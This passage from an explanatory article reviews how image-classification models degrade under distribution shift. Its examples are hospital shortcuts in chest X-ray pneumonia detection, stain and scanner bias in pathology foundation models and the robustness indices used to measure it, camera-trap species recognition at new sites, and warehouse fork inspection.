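|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

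Each of the first two networks did clearly worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Neither had a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but the collection there had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate drop would have been hard to detect.

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the mixed test, far above its score at either hospital alone. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases at these two hospitals therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, has an AUC equal to the average of those two figures, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

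To use this shortcut, a network must be able to tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

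The same problem can arise within one hospital. A network could also tell, for every test image, whether it came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used portable X-ray machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted brightness, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

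### Changes in appearance and changes in frequency

Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital without changing how the images looked. They created five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
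| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was, the better the networks did on the mixed test, but this gain did not carry over to Indiana. The networks could identify the hospital from the look of its images, which helped them predict pneumonia when it was more common at one hospital than the other. Balancing the frequencies removed the benefit of this shortcut, even though the images still looked different. The Indiana scores are too uncertain to show exactly how much the shortcut hurt performance there.

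A change in how common a disease is also matters for a network that uses no shortcut. When the researchers set the jointly trained network to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 49% of the X-rays it flagged at Mount Sinai were real cases, compared with 1.5% at NIH. Its false alarm rate was higher at NIH, but even at Mount Sinai's rate, only about 2% of the flagged NIH X-rays would have been real cases. A single hospital's AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

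If only the frequency changes, which is label shift, there is a simple correction that needs no retraining. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it, and

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease at the new hospital / odds of the disease in training)

Suppose a well-calibrated model is trained at a hospital where 34.2% of images show pneumonia, and it gives an image a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. At a hospital where only 1.2% of images do, the corrected chance is about 2.3%. This correction works only if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals. If a different scanner has changed the image, the original 50% may be wrong.

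Labels can also differ between hospitals. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Part of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore be concept shift, although Mount Sinai's patients also seem to have been sicker.

### Why tissue slides look different

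Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory preserves and cuts the tissue, then usually stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then makes a digital image. The thickness of the slice, the strength of the stain and the scanner's optics and software all affect the image, so slides from different hospitals look different. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes sensitivity to staining as still a major barrier to using models that analyse these images.

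*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, turned this problem into a standard test called Camelyon17. The model classifies small squares of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The training images come from three hospitals, the images developers use to choose settings come from a fourth, and the test images come from a fifth. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 302,436 training images and 85,054 test images.

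Half of the images from each hospital show tumours, so differences in how common cancer is cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Standard models did substantially worse after the shift on every dataset in WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that the size of the drop can be unpredictable, even among tumour detectors that were equally accurate on ordinary test images.

WILDS does not show how common such drops are, because its makers left out datasets on which the shift did little harm. Where they had enough data, they checked whether the new images were simply harder by training models on a mixture that included images from the target domain. These models did well on both domains, so the target images contained enough information to get the right answer.

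### Whether newer models encode the hospital or the disease

Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model trained on a huge number of mostly unlabelled slide images. The model turns each image into a list of features, and a hospital can train a small classifier on those features with relatively few labelled slides. The classifier will tend to treat images with similar features alike, so it may mistake a tumour for healthy tissue if the image's features are closer to those of healthy tissue from the same hospital than to those of tumours from other hospitals.

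In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (January 2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten models. For each model, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. A score above 1 means that more neighbours shared the image's cancer type than its hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features confused breast and colon cancer, the closest misleading images came from the same hospital as the test image more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

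PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026, covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index uses a different scale:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of near neighbours with the same class but from another hospital, and OS is the number with another class but from the same hospital. If a tumour image had six neighbours of the first kind and two of the second, its index would be 6/8, or 0.75. An index below 0.5 means that the hospital affects which images are near neighbours more than the biology does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy.

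Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in this index. On PathoROB's Camelyon images, between 54% and 90% of the images had no neighbours of either informative kind, so the index ignored them. Their own measure covers every image:

margin = (distance to other class, same hospital − distance to same class, other hospital) / (sum of the two distances)

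Each distance is an average over the five nearest images of that kind. A positive margin means biology matters more. For example, distances of 0.3 and 0.2 give a margin of +0.2, the median for Virchow2.

On Camelyon, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin and seven had a negative one. Even Virchow2 had a zero or negative margin on 13% of the images, and the worst model, Hibou-L, on 99%. DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was the least accurate at recognising tumours. Training on slides can thus improve a model's features for cancer while making the hospital more prominent in them.

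The results were better on the other two datasets. Only one model had a negative median on the first of these, and none did on the second. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which models encoded the hospital and scanner more prominently than the biology. That is still true of some models, but not of all the best ones.

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without making more errors, as long as that information doesn't help the classifier built on it fit the training data. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis increasingly well. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation on Camelyon of 0.88 at the training hospitals and 0.64 at new ones, where other differences also affect accuracy. In a BIFOLD example, a model confidently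 labelled a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

### Training models to ignore stains and scanners

In the PathoROB study, adjusting the colours of the slides and correcting the features afterwards reduced the drops in accuracy but did not eliminate them. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues later fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, which raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). The table shows four of the ten models.

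| Model | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Average of three datasets, before | Average of three datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Some models did badly on Camelyon, which the averages don't show. Phikon-v2's features mainly grouped those images by scanner. Images from three hospitals with the same scanner formed one cluster, while images from two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cluster for each hospital. After fine-tuning, the images grouped by tumour and healthy tissue instead, although none of these hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, a company that develops such models, and their paper does not explain the training method.

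*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes in full a similar approach that uses neighbouring slices of the same tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. In each training step, the model receives a small square of tissue and must find the same spot among 900 squares, which all have one combination of stain and scanner that differs from the first square's. Because the 900 squares don't differ in stain or scanner, the model can identify the match only from the tissue.

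This raised the PathoROB index of seven models from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers also used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. But the average AUC on 38 separate cancer-classification tasks also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

On another set of classification tests, accuracy scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. The images came from a public collection in which the site that contributed an image can indicate the type of cancer, so the models may have lost a shortcut. They may also have lost useful biological information, and the experiment does not separate the two possibilities.

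Some models may need less drastic measures. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

### The same animals at new camera sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Ecologists use them to monitor wildlife, and a single study may need models to sort pictures from hundreds of sites. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region.

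| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Animal only | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 140% |

The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new sites, so a change in species frequency probably explains little of the increase. But each site had its own mix, so a network can learn to guess the species from the background. Suppose 80% of the pictures from one camera show coyotes and 80% of those from another show rabbits. Each camera's pictures all show the same rocks, so a network that recognised only the rocks could be right 80% of the time at both sites. This would not work at a third site with different rocks.

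Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and halved the gap in percentage points, which fits this explanation, though cropping also makes the animal larger. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as camera angle, the background still visible around the animal, or lighting, since some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash.

Adding more pictures from the same sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. It was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten did not help much either, but Beery and colleagues expected that far more sites would. The WILDS version of the problem includes over 200 cameras in training, and standard models still did substantially worse at new cameras.

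Detecting animals generalised better to new sites than identifying their species. On a standard measure of detection, the detectors scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, and about 85% at both when they could use the clearest picture from each short burst. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, using a general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a smaller set of local pictures. Local labels are also necessary when a new region has species missing from the training data, because the classifier has no category for them.

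*WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to cope with changes of region and tests it on pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania and from Beery and colleagues' sites. The landscape, cameras and species all differ between these places, so a drop in accuracy would be harder to attribute to the background than in the 2018 experiment.

### Making a warehouse look like the laboratory

Sometimes developers can make the new site look more like the training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* to detect misaligned prongs on the forks of Amazon's warehouse lifts without labelling new images at every warehouse. They trained three models on laboratory images, taken with the camera facing the fork so that the lift's wall filled most of the background. At a working warehouse, they placed the camera to reproduce this view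 as closely as possible and took a picture only when a fork reached a similar position.

| Model | Score for locating fork parts, laboratory | Accuracy in judging forks, warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The laboratory scores were almost the same, so nobody could have predicted from them that RTMDet would raise a false alarm on nearly every image in the warehouse. Similar camera views were evidently not enough to make every model work there. No warehouse test used a different camera position, so the benefit of matching the views is unknown. The warehouse images also seem to have shown only normal forks, 20 of them in a single lift. Grounding DINO's 93.4% therefore shows that it raised few false alarms, but not whether it would find a damaged fork.

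At a second warehouse, wires blocked the camera position, and a fisheye camera mounted elsewhere could not capture all parts of the fork. The background also varied much more, and Liu and colleagues estimated they would need over 100,000 training images to cover it.
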